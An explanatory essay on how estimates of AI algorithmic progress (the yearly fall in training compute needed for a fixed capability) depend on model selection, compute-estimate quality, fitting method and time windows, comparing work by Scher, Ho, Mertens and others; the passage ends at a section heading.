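# Testing whether an estimate of algorithmic progress depends on a few AI models

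## What is estimated, and why a few models can decide it

Algorithmic progress is the factor by which the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of AI capability falls each year. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. At a rate of 3× a year, a benchmark score that took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach in January 2024 takes 3 × 10²⁴ in January 2025 and 10²⁴ in January 2026. Developers often don't disclose their training compute, so many of the figures in use are outside estimates.

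The name "algorithmic progress" is a bit of a misnomer. Better training data also reduces the compute requirement, and most estimates don't separate its effect from that of better algorithms. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, which tracks AI models and their training compute, therefore uses the term "software progress" in a 2026 newsletter post. He suspects that data accounts for most of it.

The size of the rate matters for policy. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, points out that any legal limit on training compute has to come down as algorithms improve. It quotes published rates from 3× to 60× a year. The compute needed for a given capability falls a thousandfold in a little over six years at 3×, and in about twenty months at 60×.

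### Catching up and moving the frontier

Part of that spread comes from people measuring different things. Aaron Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, separates catch-up progress from progress at the frontier. Catch-up progress is how quickly others can use less compute to match a capability that some model has already reached. Estimating it requires release dates, benchmark scores and compute estimates, all of which are at least roughly observable.

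Progress at the frontier is harder to measure. It is the rate at which better algorithms would raise the best available capability, given some assumed growth in compute. Measuring it properly would require knowing what the methods of 2012, for example, could have achieved with an enormous training run, and nobody ran that experiment in 2012. Researchers instead train models of several sizes with the same recipe and extrapolate.

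Catch-up may well be faster than progress at the frontier, because a developer who follows knows the goal is reachable and can use distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one that already has the capability. But if extra compute brings sharply diminishing returns at the frontier, better algorithms could be worth a great deal there. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025. They attribute 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier to training compute, but find that further down the range, efficiency gains let much smaller models reach scores that once required large ones. A catch-up rate of 60× is therefore poor evidence that the best models get 60 times more out of each operation every year.

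A single yearly factor also assumes that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by comparing the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer's advantage was 6.3× at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26× at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. They also found that, at 2023 compute levels, this one design change accounts for 72% of the efficiency gains they measured, in log terms. If these findings are right, a developer who only trains an existing design with more compute will seem to have made algorithmic progress. However, their experiments were small, and applying the results to frontier training runs means extrapolating over about five orders of magnitude.

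### Two ways to get a rate

The more intuitive approach, which Ho nicknames "lines on a graph", fixes a capability threshold, which is a score on a capability index that combines many benchmarks into one number per model. The analyst lists every model at or above the threshold in order of release, then removes any that used at least as much compute as an earlier model on the list. The remaining models form the efficiency frontier for that threshold. Fitting a straight line to the logarithm of their compute against release date gives the log slope, which is the fall in required compute in powers of ten per year.

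Scher did this with Epoch AI's compute estimates at every fifth point from 5 to 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. The top threshold had only one frontier model, too few to fit a line, which left twelve slopes. Their median is 1.21, and their weighted mean, with weights Scher chose by judgement, is 1.76.

The other approach writes down an equation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use

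C = k · log F + b

where C is a model's capability score, F its training compute, and log the natural logarithm. The compute slope k is the gain in score from more compute when algorithms and data stay the same. Whatever compute does not account for goes into b, the model's algorithmic quality.

Comparing two models with the same capability turns this into a rate. The older model has compute F₁ and quality b₁, and the newer one has F₂ and b₂. Since their scores are equal, k · log F₁ + b₁ = k · log F₂ + b₂, so F₁/F₂ = exp((b₂ − b₁)/k). If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute requirement falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). Ho and colleagues get k = 0.168 from three families of Llama models, each family sharing one training recipe. They get Δb = 0.297 from models at the capability frontier, those that scored higher than any earlier model on release. With these values, the compute requirement falls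 by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, apply much the same logic to a different measure, the length of software task (in human working time) that an AI agent completes in half of its attempts. They estimate algorithmic progress by dividing the growth rate of this "time horizon" by its responsiveness to training compute, then subtracting the growth rate of compute. The responsiveness figure comes from just two model families, and any error in it directly affects the estimate.

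Both approaches are limited by the shortage of data. Threshold lines need no value for k, but they discard most of the models. The equation can use more models to track b, but it relies on a k estimated from very few.

### Converting between units

Authors report log slopes, yearly factors and halving times, sometimes all three in one paper. For a log slope s, the yearly factor is 10^s and the halving time in months is 12 · log₁₀(2)/s, or about 3.6/s.

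| Log slope | Factor per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 3× | 7.6 months |
| 0.78 | 6× | 4.6 months |
| 1.00 | 10× | 3.6 months |
| 1.21 | 16× | 3.0 months |
| 1.76 | 57× | 2.1 months |

Economists tend to give growth rates in natural logarithms, which need dividing by 2.303 to convert them to powers of ten. Without that conversion, very different rates can look almost identical. Whitfill and colleagues report a rate of 1.265 in natural logs, which means 3.5× a year, while Scher reports a median of 1.21 in powers of ten, which means 16× a year.

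### The published estimates

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, was for some time the standard reference. It covers 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and deals only with pre-training, the initial and usually largest stage of training. It estimates a halving time of 8.4 months, or 2.7× a year, which people usually round to 3×. It is still in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, gives a range of roughly 2–6× from a 2024 study. But it is now better treated as a historical estimate, because its data stop before reasoning models and most of the recent work on post-training, the stages that refine a model after pre-training.

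In newer work, Mertens and colleagues find that progress shared across the whole industry cut compute requirements by a factor of 7.5 over their observation window. That is about 3.5× a year, counting the roughly nineteen months between the midpoints of their first and last periods. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), which gives the most recent figure, pools four earlier estimates into a rate of 0.92 in natural logs, or 2.5× a year. Half the weight in that pool goes to the falling price of running models, so the rate only partly measures training efficiency.

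| Source | Factor per year | Interval | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | 3× | 95%: 1.8×–6.3×; later 1.5×–64× on updated data | Pre-training, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6× | 1×–50× across three Llama families | Models at the capability frontier |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | 3.5× (Epoch AI lists 3×) | 95%: 1.9×–37× | Time horizon on software tasks |
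| Gundlach and colleagues (2025) | 2.2× at 10²³ FLOP, by Epoch AI's conversion | None given | Small experiments, extrapolated |
| Scher (2025), median slope | 16× | None given | Catch-up, 2023–2025 |
| Scher (2025), weighted mean slope | 57×, rounded to 60× | None given | Same data |
| Scher (2025), overall judgement | 20× | 80%: 2×–200× | Catch-up, including the coming year |
| Anson Ho for Epoch AI (2026), best guess | 10× | 80%: 2×–50× | All training compute, post-training included |
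| Mertens and colleagues (2026) | About 3.5× (7.5× in total) | None given | Industry-wide progress only |
| Tadepalli (2026) | 2.5× | 1.5×–7.5× | Pool, half of it prices for running models |

The top row shows that a central estimate can stay the same for years while becoming much less certain. When Epoch AI recomputed the interval on updated data, the central estimate stayed at 3×, but the upper end rose from about 6× to 64×.

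*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that the cluster of well-known estimates around 3× should not reassure us, because they measure different quantities, some related to training and others to running a finished model. The essay puts gains in the core learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the Transformer, at less than 10× in total, or about 30% a year. That number is a guess, and its author admits to having no experience of training language models. The objection that the estimates measure different quantities is better supported. Three of the four rates in Tadepalli's pool lie between 0.92 and 1.17 in natural logs, but one of those comes from running costs and another from image classification. The fourth, which counts only gains that do not depend on scale, is 0.09.

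### How a handful of models can move the answer

In Scher's main data set, 80 models score 5 or more on the index, and seven of them make up the line for that threshold. Fifteen models score 45 or more, and six of them make up that line. Each of the twelve lines has two to eight frontier models.

These twelve lines are not separate pieces of evidence, because some of them share models. Four lines start with GPT-4, released in March 2023, because no earlier model in the data set scores 5 or more. Five lines end on the same day, 10 September 2025, presumably with the same model. A wrong compute estimate for a shared model would change several slopes together.

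Statisticians have three words that help here. Leverage is a point's capacity to move the fitted line because of where it sits. For an ordinary least-squares line through release dates tᵢ and log compute values yᵢ, with average date t̄, the log slope is

s = −Σ(tᵢ − t̄)yᵢ / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

so each model's compute counts in proportion to its distance from the average date. A model from the middle of the period has next to no leverage. The earliest and latest models have the most.

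An outlier is a point far from the pattern that the others make. Influence is the amount by which the estimate changes when one removes the point, and it takes leverage and a departure from the pattern together to produce much of it. The last model on a line has high leverage, but if it lies exactly where the rest would predict, dropping it leaves the slope alone. A wild compute estimate halfway along shifts the line up or down and barely tilts it. (With threshold lines removal has a second effect, since models that the deleted one had kept off the frontier can come back in.)

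Short lines are the worst case because every point on them is an end point. The line for scores of 50 and above joins two models released 36 days apart, on 5 August and 10 September 2025. Its slope of 0.325 implies that the later model used about 7% less compute, which is a rate of 2.1× a year. If the later model's true compute were half the estimate, the line would give roughly 2,400× a year. Errors of that size are plausible, since Scher describes the methodology for such estimates as shaky. He gave this line no weight in the mean, but it still counts towards the median.

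Ho gives an even stranger example. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used around five times less compute. The two companies probably just spent very different amounts on similar products in the same summer. Nobody, including Ho, believes the gap reflects a trend, which would mean a fivefold gain every month, or a gain of 5¹² (about 244 million) times a year.

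The last step of the calculation makes this worse by turning the slope into an exponent. Adding 0.3 to any log slope doubles the yearly rate. The gap of 0.55 between Scher's median and his weighted mean multiplies the rate by three and a half. His steepest line, at the threshold of 45, has a slope of 4.48, or about 30,000× a year. If one averaged the twelve yearly factors without taking logs, that single line would raise the average to about 2,500×.

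The equation approach has the same weakness, though less visibly, because k is in the denominator of an exponent. If Δb stays the same, lowering k by 10% raises Ho and colleagues' estimate from 6× to 7×. Their k is based on twelve models, four from each Llama family, and they attribute much of their uncertainty to it.

### Two meanings of "model selection"

In statistics, "model selection" means choosing an equation. In this field the data points are AI models, so the phrase can also mean choosing which AI models to include, and a claim that a result is "robust to model selection" may refer to either. Calling the equation and its settings the "specification" is clearer.

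The estimated rate can change a lot with the choice of AI models and the choice of specification. Mertens and colleagues tracked the smallest model that reaches 15% on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge and reasoning, after adjusting for random guessing. Among major developers, the compute of that model fell 50-fold over the period they studied. When they included small developers and kept the threshold and method the same, it fell about 8,000-fold. In the benchmark-stitching work of Ho and colleagues, the rate varies with the specification. Their main method gives 6× a year, a direct reading of threshold lines gives about 10×, and an ordinary regression gives 20×.

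Some decisions involve both the analysis settings and the choice of data. Restricting a fit to frontier models is a setting, but it also determines which systems are included, and it selects different ones whenever the data change. The distinction between settings and data matters most when someone reports a passed test. If the slope stays steady when models are removed one at a time, no single system is responsible for the result, but the equation could still be wrong. If efficiency gains depend on scale, as experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest, every subset of the data could agree on a rate that holds only for training runs of a certain size.

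## Deciding which models enter the data

An estimate of algorithmic progress uses each model's release date, capability score and training compute. Release dates are easy to find, but scores and compute figures are often missing or doubtful, and each decision about which models to keep can change the estimated rate. Scher's work shows this best, because he reran his threshold lines under several inclusion rules and published the results.

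### Checking the compute estimates

Scher's early runs took every compute figure straight from Epoch AI's database and gave rates as high as 200× a year. A couple of models with wrong entries, including Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Cohere's Aya Expanse 8B, caused these high rates. He looked into some of the models that moved the trend lines most and corrected by hand the figures he thought were wrong. His published rates of 16× and 57× come from the corrected data.

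Such errors are easy to make. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a page of the database's documentation, a common way to estimate a language model's training compute is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens (fragments of text) and then by six. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters and trained on 18 trillion tokens, which gives 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Some models use only part of their network for each token, so only their active parameters count. Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 30 billion parameters but activates about 3 billion, so using the total would inflate its compute estimate about tenfold.

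When a developer discloses only its hardware, Epoch AI estimates training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed that real training runs achieve, typically 30–50%. When the hardware is also undisclosed, it sometimes infers compute from benchmark scores, based on how much compute other models needed to score as well. These benchmark-based estimates are unsuitable for a study of algorithmic progress because they assume that a model is about as efficient as its peers, and efficiency is what the analyst wants to measure. Epoch AI also warns against using them to relate benchmarks to compute. The database records which method produced each figure, so these estimates are easy to remove.

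Epoch AI also grades its records by confidence. It expects a "Confident" figure to be within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "Likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "Speculative" one within a factor of 31, each with 90% probability. The grade covers parameters and dataset size as well as compute, and reflects whichever is least certain. A model with a precise compute figure can therefore have a poor grade if its dataset size is uncertain.

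Scher's main results use Confident and Likely estimates. He also ran the analysis with all estimates and with Confident ones alone. The table gives the log slope at each threshold, with the number of frontier models in brackets.

| Threshold | All estimates | Confident and Likely | Confident only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.24 (8) | 1.20 (7) | 0.51 (5) |
| 10 | 1.85 (3) | 1.85 (3) | 0.06 (2) |
| 15 | 1.04 (6) | 1.04 (6) | 1.52 (5) |
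| 20 | 0.93 (8) | 0.93 (8) | 1.61 (7) |
| 25 | 2.07 (7) | 2.32 (7) | 2.43 (6) |
| 30 | 1.22 (5) | 1.22 (5) | 1.01 (7) |
| 35 | 1.53 (6) | 1.41 (5) | 1.28 (7) |
| 40 | 1.22 (6) | 1.22 (6) | 1.22 (6) |
| 45 | 4.48 (6) | 4.48 (6) | 4.29 (3) |
| 50 | 16.42 (3) | 0.32 (2) | 0.32 (2) |
| 55 | 9.35 (3) | 1.05 (2) | 0.75 (2) |
| 60 | 8.16 (3) | 0.75 (2) | 0.75 (2) |
| 65 | 9.33 (3) | No line | No line |

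Adding the less certain estimates changes no slope by more than 0.25 at thresholds up to 45. At 50, it raises the slope from 0.32 to 16.42, or from 2.1× a year to about 26 quadrillion× a year. It adds two models at that threshold. One is Grok 4, which is now the first point on the line, so the line starts on 9 July 2025 and spans nine weeks.

The poor compute estimate for Grok 4 explains at most part of the absurd slope. If the other two models on the line are the same as before, which the dates suggest, the slope implies that Grok 4 used about a thousand times as much compute as the model that followed it in August. Even if the estimate for Grok 4 were 31 times too high, the edge of the Speculative range, the slope would still be more than 100 million times a year. The main cause is that xAI used a great deal of compute on a model that others matched within weeks. The confidence filter therefore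 removes the slope mostly by luck.

Insisting on Confident estimates doesn't settle matters either. At a threshold of 10 the rate drops from 70× to 1.2× a year, while at 20 it rises from 9× to 40×. The stricter filter removes GPT-4, the first model on the four lowest lines, and the replacements came out between four and sixteen months later. (The changes at thresholds of 50 and above don't affect Scher's weighted mean, because he gave those thresholds no weight.)

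GPT-4 is another reason to look up grades by hand. Epoch AI's documentation uses it as an example of a Speculative estimate, because the estimate relies on secondhand reports about hardware and training time. Yet GPT-4 passed Scher's main filter, so the entry he used presumably had a better grade. If it had been graded Speculative, the filter would have excluded it, and four of his twelve lines would have lost their first model.

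### Distilled models

The compute figure for a distilled model normally excludes the compute used to train the larger model it imitates. Ho and colleagues dropped distilled models from their main analysis because they wanted to know how capability depends on the compute of the final training run, and a distilled model also benefits from the larger model's compute.

Scher considers the exclusion unprincipled for catch-up progress, because later developers can use existing models to generate training data or teach smaller models, and by default they will. A forecast of how soon others can reach a given capability cheaply should therefore include these methods. He notes, however, that developers can restrict access to their models, as Anthropic reportedly did when it cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude.

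I find no reason to prefer one rule for every purpose.

 

Whether to include distilled models should depend on what the estimate is for. Someone setting a legal limit on training compute should include them, because they want to know what a developer with access to a stronger model can do. Someone asking what a developer could do without that access should try to exclude them.

Distilled models are hard to exclude in practice. Developers often don't say whether they distilled a model, and Ho and colleagues point out that even a leading model such as OpenAI's o3 may have learned partly from GPT-4.5. Models trained on synthetic data, meaning text that other models wrote, are also hard to exclude. Many recent models probably used some, and there is no obvious cutoff for how much should disqualify a model.

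Ho and colleagues therefore ran the analysis both ways and got about 6× a year without distilled models and about 5× with them. The difference is too small to interpret. Their published inputs for the run with distilled models, a yearly quality gain of 0.3 and a compute slope of 0.1625, would give 6.3× if they were exact, so rounding alone could account for the gap. Keeping distilled models also let them add a fourth model family, Qwen 2.5, when estimating the compute slope, so the runs differ in more than one way. The test can only remove models that are known to be distilled, so it suggests that those models don't drive the result but doesn't show that distillation doesn't matter.

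### Closed models without a compute estimate

A model with no compute figure can't appear on an efficiency frontier, however well it performs. Most models without a compute figure are closed, meaning the developer offers access but doesn't release the model itself.

Compute estimates are scarcer for more capable models. Scher also analysed prices per token, which requires no compute figures, and that data set had 139 models scoring 5 or more on the index. Only 80 models at that level had Confident or Likely compute estimates. At 50 or more, there were 36 models with price data and 10 with such compute estimates, and at 65 or more there were 10 and 2. His data date from December 2025.

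Epoch AI's database overview gives no equivalent count for 2026 releases, though it says that coverage depends on what developers publish. The analyst has to make the count from the downloadable file. Counting only "frontier models" would be misleading, because Epoch AI defines them as models in the top ten by training compute at release. A model without a compute estimate can't enter that ranking, so coverage will look complete no matter what developers withhold. A better starting point is a list of the highest-scoring models, with a note of how many have compute figures.

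Scher and a critic disagree about which way missing models bias the estimated rate. Scher gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which is missing from the data. If it were included, it would be the first model at the capability level where Grok 3 now starts the line. It plausibly used less compute than Grok 3, in which case Grok 3 would never have been on the frontier and the line would be less steep. The critic agrees that starting from models like Grok is a problem, but would usually expect missing closed models to make the estimated rate too low.

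Both can be right, because the effect depends on when the missing model came out. If a line falls from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP over a year, the estimated rate is 100×. If an unrecorded model had used 10²⁵ FLOP to reach the same score just before the first model on the line, the true rate would be about 10×. If it had instead used 10²³ FLOP and come out just before the last model, the true rate would be about 1,000×. The first kind of omission seems to affect Scher's data at both ends of the scale. GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 8.3 and came out before GPT-4, but has no compute estimate. It probably used less compute than GPT-4, in which case GPT-4 should not be on the line for a threshold of 5.

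Small models are also often missing from the data. Epoch AI notes that models trained with less compute are less likely to meet its notability criteria or to have public documentation. Low-compute models from obscure developers can determine where a trend line ends, as in the jump from 50-fold to 8,000-fold in Mertens and colleagues' data, so leaving them out probably makes estimated rates too low.

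One response is to use only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their developers tend to disclose more, so the compute figures are better, but the resulting rate describes only those developers' algorithmic progress.

The choice of models also affects estimates based on prices. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measures how fast the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls. It includes a separate estimate for open-weight models, because many companies can host them and competition should keep their prices close to cost. Among models on the frontier of price and performance, using only open-weight models lowered the yearly fall from 5.3× to 4.6× on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and from 11.7× to 4.7× on competition mathematics. Adjusted for cheaper hardware, the open-weight figures are 3.2× and 3.3×, the basis for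 the paper's estimate of 3× a year for algorithmic progress.

That agreement disappears without the frontier restriction. For all open-weight models, the price of a given score on GPQA Diamond fell by only 1.2× a year, less than cheaper hardware alone would explain. The hardware-adjusted figure is therefore 0.85×, which would mean efficiency got worse, although the 90% interval runs from 0.4× to 1.7×. Their case for open models also concerns profit margins, which aren't part of training compute, so it doesn't carry over to a compute-based estimate. The argument for using open models there is that better data is available for them.

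### Reasoning models and doubtful scores

Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, which raises their scores but uses more inference compute, the compute needed to run a finished model. Scher scores each model at its highest reasoning effort and counts only training compute, so a recent model can look more efficient in training partly because it uses more inference compute.

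His comparison of two Qwen models shows how large this can be. Qwen3-30B-A3B was released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and got better results with about eleven times less training compute. But it needed around 60 million output tokens to complete the index's tests, against 8.5 million for the older model. He estimated that this made it about eleven times more expensive to run, at $38 against $3.40. Reasoning doesn't explain all of the reduction in training compute, however. Scher also compared the base versions of the two models, before the training that turns them into assistants, and found them very close in capability.

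Scher doesn't think inference compute is a major concern for his purpose. He argues that if a model can do something dangerous, the cost of each attempt is usually trivial, and he cites a study in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. His critic replies that training compute is no longer a good proxy for the total cost of a capability, though it used to be, and that the cost of running the model does matter for economically useful tasks. The critic's argument is stronger if the rate is meant to describe what capabilities cost. Scher's choice is reasonable for a rule that regulates training runs, but he should be able to say how much of the gain remains with reasoning turned off.

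The choice of setting decides which thresholds a model reaches. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores about 41 on the index without reasoning and 49.9 with it. Artificial Analysis, which publishes the index, displays the higher score as 50, but Scher used unrounded scores, so the model misses the threshold of 50. With rounding, it would start the line for that threshold in the version with all estimates, more than four months before Grok 4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet probably used much less compute than Grok 4, which would then drop off the line, and the slope of 16.42 would disappear.

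Some of the scores are estimates. Artificial Analysis marks certain models, especially older ones, as awaiting independent evaluation, but doesn't make clear where their provisional scores come from. The data feed that Scher used doesn't flag these models, and he didn't remove them by hand. Since older models start the lines, errors in their scores can shift the lines a lot. Ho and colleagues guard against unreliable scores by dropping any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks. When they relaxed this rule, more models had implausibly high or low capability scores.

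Later models may also have inflated scores because their developers trained towards popular benchmarks, or because test questions leaked into the training data. This can distort an estimate even when the models are ranked correctly. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) built a capability scale to track AI prices at constant quality, then removed six benchmarks that showed possible signs of leakage. The ranking of models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998. But under one of the three treatments of measurement error, the estimated yearly fall in prices shrank from 59% to 32%, because the distances between models had changed.

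This is price data, but the equation C = k · log F + b also relies on distances between scores, so it has the same weakness. Threshold lines depend only on which models reach the threshold, so stretching the scale doesn't affect them as long as the threshold moves with it.

### The time window

A longer time window gives more leverage for estimating the trend and usually includes more models, but it can mix periods in which progress may have had different causes, such as the years before and after reasoning models appeared.

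Scher tried starting the data in July 2024. His median slope went from 1.21 to 1.22 and his weighted mean from 1.76 to 1.85, so the rates became 17× and 71× a year. This stability is weak evidence that the window doesn't matter, because the cutoff could change only the four lowest of his twelve lines. The other eight start after it anyway, since no model in his main data scored 25 or more before 23 July 2024.

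Ho and colleagues used data from 2023 onwards because earlier results are sparse. They acknowledge that this choice gives the analyst extra freedom and risks fitting the result to the data. Including the earlier models lowered their estimate of growth in frontier capability from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year. They call their findings similar overall, which is fair for the general picture, but a drop of about a quarter would matter in a calculation that uses the growth rate in an exponent.

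Short windows also magnify errors in compute. If each log compute value has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the standard error of the log slope is

σ / √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

where tᵢ are the release dates and t̄ is their average. Scher's line for a threshold of 45 has six models over about seven months, and his line for a threshold of 5 has seven models over almost two and a half years. If the models were evenly spaced and every estimate had a Likely grade, compute errors alone would make the yearly rate uncertain by a factor of about 130 in either direction on the short line, and about 3 on the long one. (The calculation ignores the further problem that a frontier tends to pick out models whose compute is underestimated.)

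A minimum span is therefore more useful than a minimum number of models. But requiring a full year would leave Scher with only his four lowest thresholds, which all start with GPT-4 and give estimates of 9× to 70× a year. He would have no estimate for more capable models.

Adding or dropping a single month changes the estimate from Zhu's price data. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40% a year. Starting one month later gives 35%, because February 2025 was one of two months that together account for half of the total decline. Adding August 2026 gives 52%, but that increase is spurious. Zhu took the August prices from live pages and all earlier prices from archived ones, and the models priced in both July and August had a median price change of zero.

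The estimated trend in the price per completed task is even less stable. In natural logs, the price rises by 0.31 a year in a series that starts in April 2025 and by 0.79 in one that starts in September 2025, but falls by 0.48 in one that starts in March 2026. The three series also differ in method, and all their 95% intervals include zero. An analyst who ran only one series could still have reported a rise or a fall, depending on which one they chose. Zhu reported a per-task result in the first version of the paper and withdrew it in the revision.

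### Fix the criteria first and publish the exclusions

Almost every choice above can reasonably be made either way, so it is easy to settle on whichever version gives a believable rate. Writing down the inclusion criteria before fitting any slope guards against this. The criteria should state the acceptable compute grades and estimation methods, the treatment of distilled and closed models, the reasoning setting and rounding of scores, and the dates and minimum span of a line.

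Errors will still turn up afterwards, as they did for Scher, and the analyst should correct them. But if the analyst checks only the models that make a slope look absurd, the corrections will be biased, because errors that make a slope look sensible will go unnoticed. It is better to check every model on a frontier, and the models that would replace it if it were removed, before looking at the result.

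Zhu set a good precedent for changing the rules late. He registered the analysis in advance, and his original rule would have kept August 2026 in the data. He overruled it after seeing the August figure, disclosed the change, and reported the rate with and without August. An estimate of algorithmic progress should likewise list every excluded model, the criterion that removed it, and whether the analyst excluded it before or after seeing the slope.

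## Fitting the frontier or all models

After choosing which models to include in the data, the analyst must decide whether to fit the trend line to the most efficient models, the most capable ones or all of them. Each choice estimates a different quantity. Fitting only record-setting models also introduces biases, which can be larger than the progress being measured.

### Building an efficiency frontier

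The procedure for building an efficiency frontier has five steps:

1. Choose a capability threshold and keep every model that scores at or above it.
2. Sort these models by release date. If several came out on the same day, keep the one with the least compute.
3. Go through the list in order and keep a running minimum of training compute.
4. Put the first model on the frontier, then each later model that beats the running minimum.
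5. Fit a least-squares line to the base-10 logarithm of the frontier models' compute against release date. The log slope is the line's gradient with the sign reversed.

Here is an example with five invented models, all of which reach the threshold.

| Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Lowest compute so far | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 10²⁵ | None | Yes |
| April 2024 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | No |
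| July 2024 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | Yes |
| October 2024 | 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁴ | No |
| January 2025 | 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²⁴ | Yes |

A line through the three frontier models has a log slope of 1, or 10× a year. A line through all five has a slope of 0.59, or 3.9× a year, mainly because of the October model. That model may be far more capable than the threshold requires, in which case its compute is a poor measure of the compute needed to reach the threshold. A fit to all models therefore has to account for how capable each one is.

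Fitting only the record-setting models also ignores the time since the last record. Scher's line for a threshold of 10 is fitted to three models, released between March 2023 and April 2024, and gives 70× a year. His data run to December 2025, but no later model broke the record. The record fell about 280-fold in total, so spreading the fall over the whole 33 months gives about 8× a year. (Developers may have had little reason to train cheaper models at such a low level.) Fitting a line to the running minimum for each month would count the months without a new record. But the monthly values mostly repeat each other, so the usual standard errors would be much too small.

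Ho and colleagues use bands of capability instead of open-ended thresholds. Each band is 0.3 units wide on their scale, and they fit a line if at least three models in the band set records. This avoids comparing a weak model with a much stronger one. But it excludes a later model that scores above the band with less compute, even though that model is good evidence that the compute needed to reach the lower score has fallen.

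### Which question each fit answers

The efficiency frontier shows the least training compute anyone is known to have used to reach a given capability. A regulator setting a limit on training compute needs this figure, because a single developer with an efficient method could reach that capability while staying under the limit.

The capability frontier reflects the leading developers, who often care more about having the best model than about saving compute, so their models may not be the most efficient of their time. Ho and colleagues' rate of 6× a year comes from this frontier. They also ran the calculation on what they call the frontier of algorithmic quality, which is the models with the highest b in C = k · log F + b at any given time. This gave about 9× a year, with estimates from 3× to 40×.

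The quality frontier was also faster than the other frontier, at 3.5× against 2.7×, when the compute slope k was estimated from all models instead of from the Llama families. With either estimate of k, quality rose about a quarter faster each year on the quality frontier. But this difference is small compared with the uncertainty in k. With k from Llama 2 alone, both frontiers give 4×, and with k from Llama 3.1 alone, they give 20× and 30×. For the quality frontier, k determines which models have the highest b as well as how a gain in b converts into compute.

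Another approach is to fix the compute and track the best score. Ho and colleagues took models within a factor of √2 of a given compute level and fitted a line to the record scores. Across 19 compute levels, capability rose by between 0.1 and 1.6 units a year, with a median of about 0.4. With their main value of k, 0.168, a gain of 0.4 units a year would correspond to algorithmic progress of about 11× a year. This approach is useful for predicting how capable models under a fixed compute limit will become.

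Fitting all models describes typical practice, including that of developers well behind the best methods, so the estimate depends on who releases models. If many inexperienced developers enter the field, average efficiency can fall while the best methods keep improving. The difference can be large, as Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues' price data showed for open-weight models.

However, fitting all models doesn't always give a slower rate of progress. Ho and colleagues' regression on all their models gave 20× a year, but it also estimated k and the time trend together. The gap between 20× and 6× therefore reflects changes in both the models and the specification, so it doesn't show that typical developers improved faster than leading ones.

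### More models, lower minimum

A model gets onto the efficiency frontier because its compute estimate is low, and the estimate may be low because it is wrong. Models with overestimated compute mostly drop off the frontier, so the errors don't cancel out. The frontier therefore sits too low, and it sinks further as the number of models grows.

To see how much this matters, suppose every model at a threshold truly used the same amount of compute, so there is no progress, and that each compute estimate has an independent, normally distributed error. Let the standard deviation of that error be 0.3 powers of ten, which is about the error of a "Confident" compute estimate.

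With n models, the expected minimum is 0.3 · mₙ powers of ten below the true value, where mₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. Since mₙ is 0.85 for three models and 2.04 for thirty, the expected minimum is 0.25 powers of ten too low with three models and 0.61 too low with thirty. If the first year has three models and the second has thirty, the expected minimum falls by about 0.36 powers of ten between them, and the analyst would report algorithmic progress of 2.3× a year when nothing had improved. With "Likely" estimates, whose errors are about twice as large, the false rate would be about 5× a year.

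The running minimum drifts down somewhat even if the number of releases per year stays constant, because it covers every model released so far. With ten models a year and errors of 0.3, the errors alone would lower the minimum by a factor of 1.25 in the second year and 1.13 in the third. If compute requirements really are falling quickly, old models soon become unlikely to set the minimum, and the bias depends mostly on the number of recent models.

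Real differences in efficiency have a similar effect. If developers' results vary by luck, a year with more attempts will probably produce a best model that needs less compute, even if methods have not improved on average. Whether this counts as bias depends on the question. A model that really needed very little compute belongs in an estimate of the least compute known to be enough to reach a capability, because others may be able to copy it, but it is poor evidence about typical practice. A model that only appears to have needed little compute because of an error is not useful for either purpose.

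Errors in scores add to the problem, because a low-compute model with an inflated score can cross a threshold it shouldn't reach and become the new minimum. In Scher's data, the lines for thresholds of 15, 20 and 25 all end on 15 July 2025, apparently with EXAONE 4.0 1.2B, a very small model from LG. A mistake in its score or its compute would affect all three slopes. Scher's early runs included wrong database entries, so such models are worth checking by hand.

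A rough check is to compare equal numbers of models. If one year has 3 models and the next has 30, the analyst can draw 3 at random from the second year, record the lowest compute among them, and repeat this many times. The average of these minimums is a fairer comparison with the first year's minimum. If most of the apparent progress disappears, it came from the larger number of models rather than from a general fall in compute.

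### A wasteful first model

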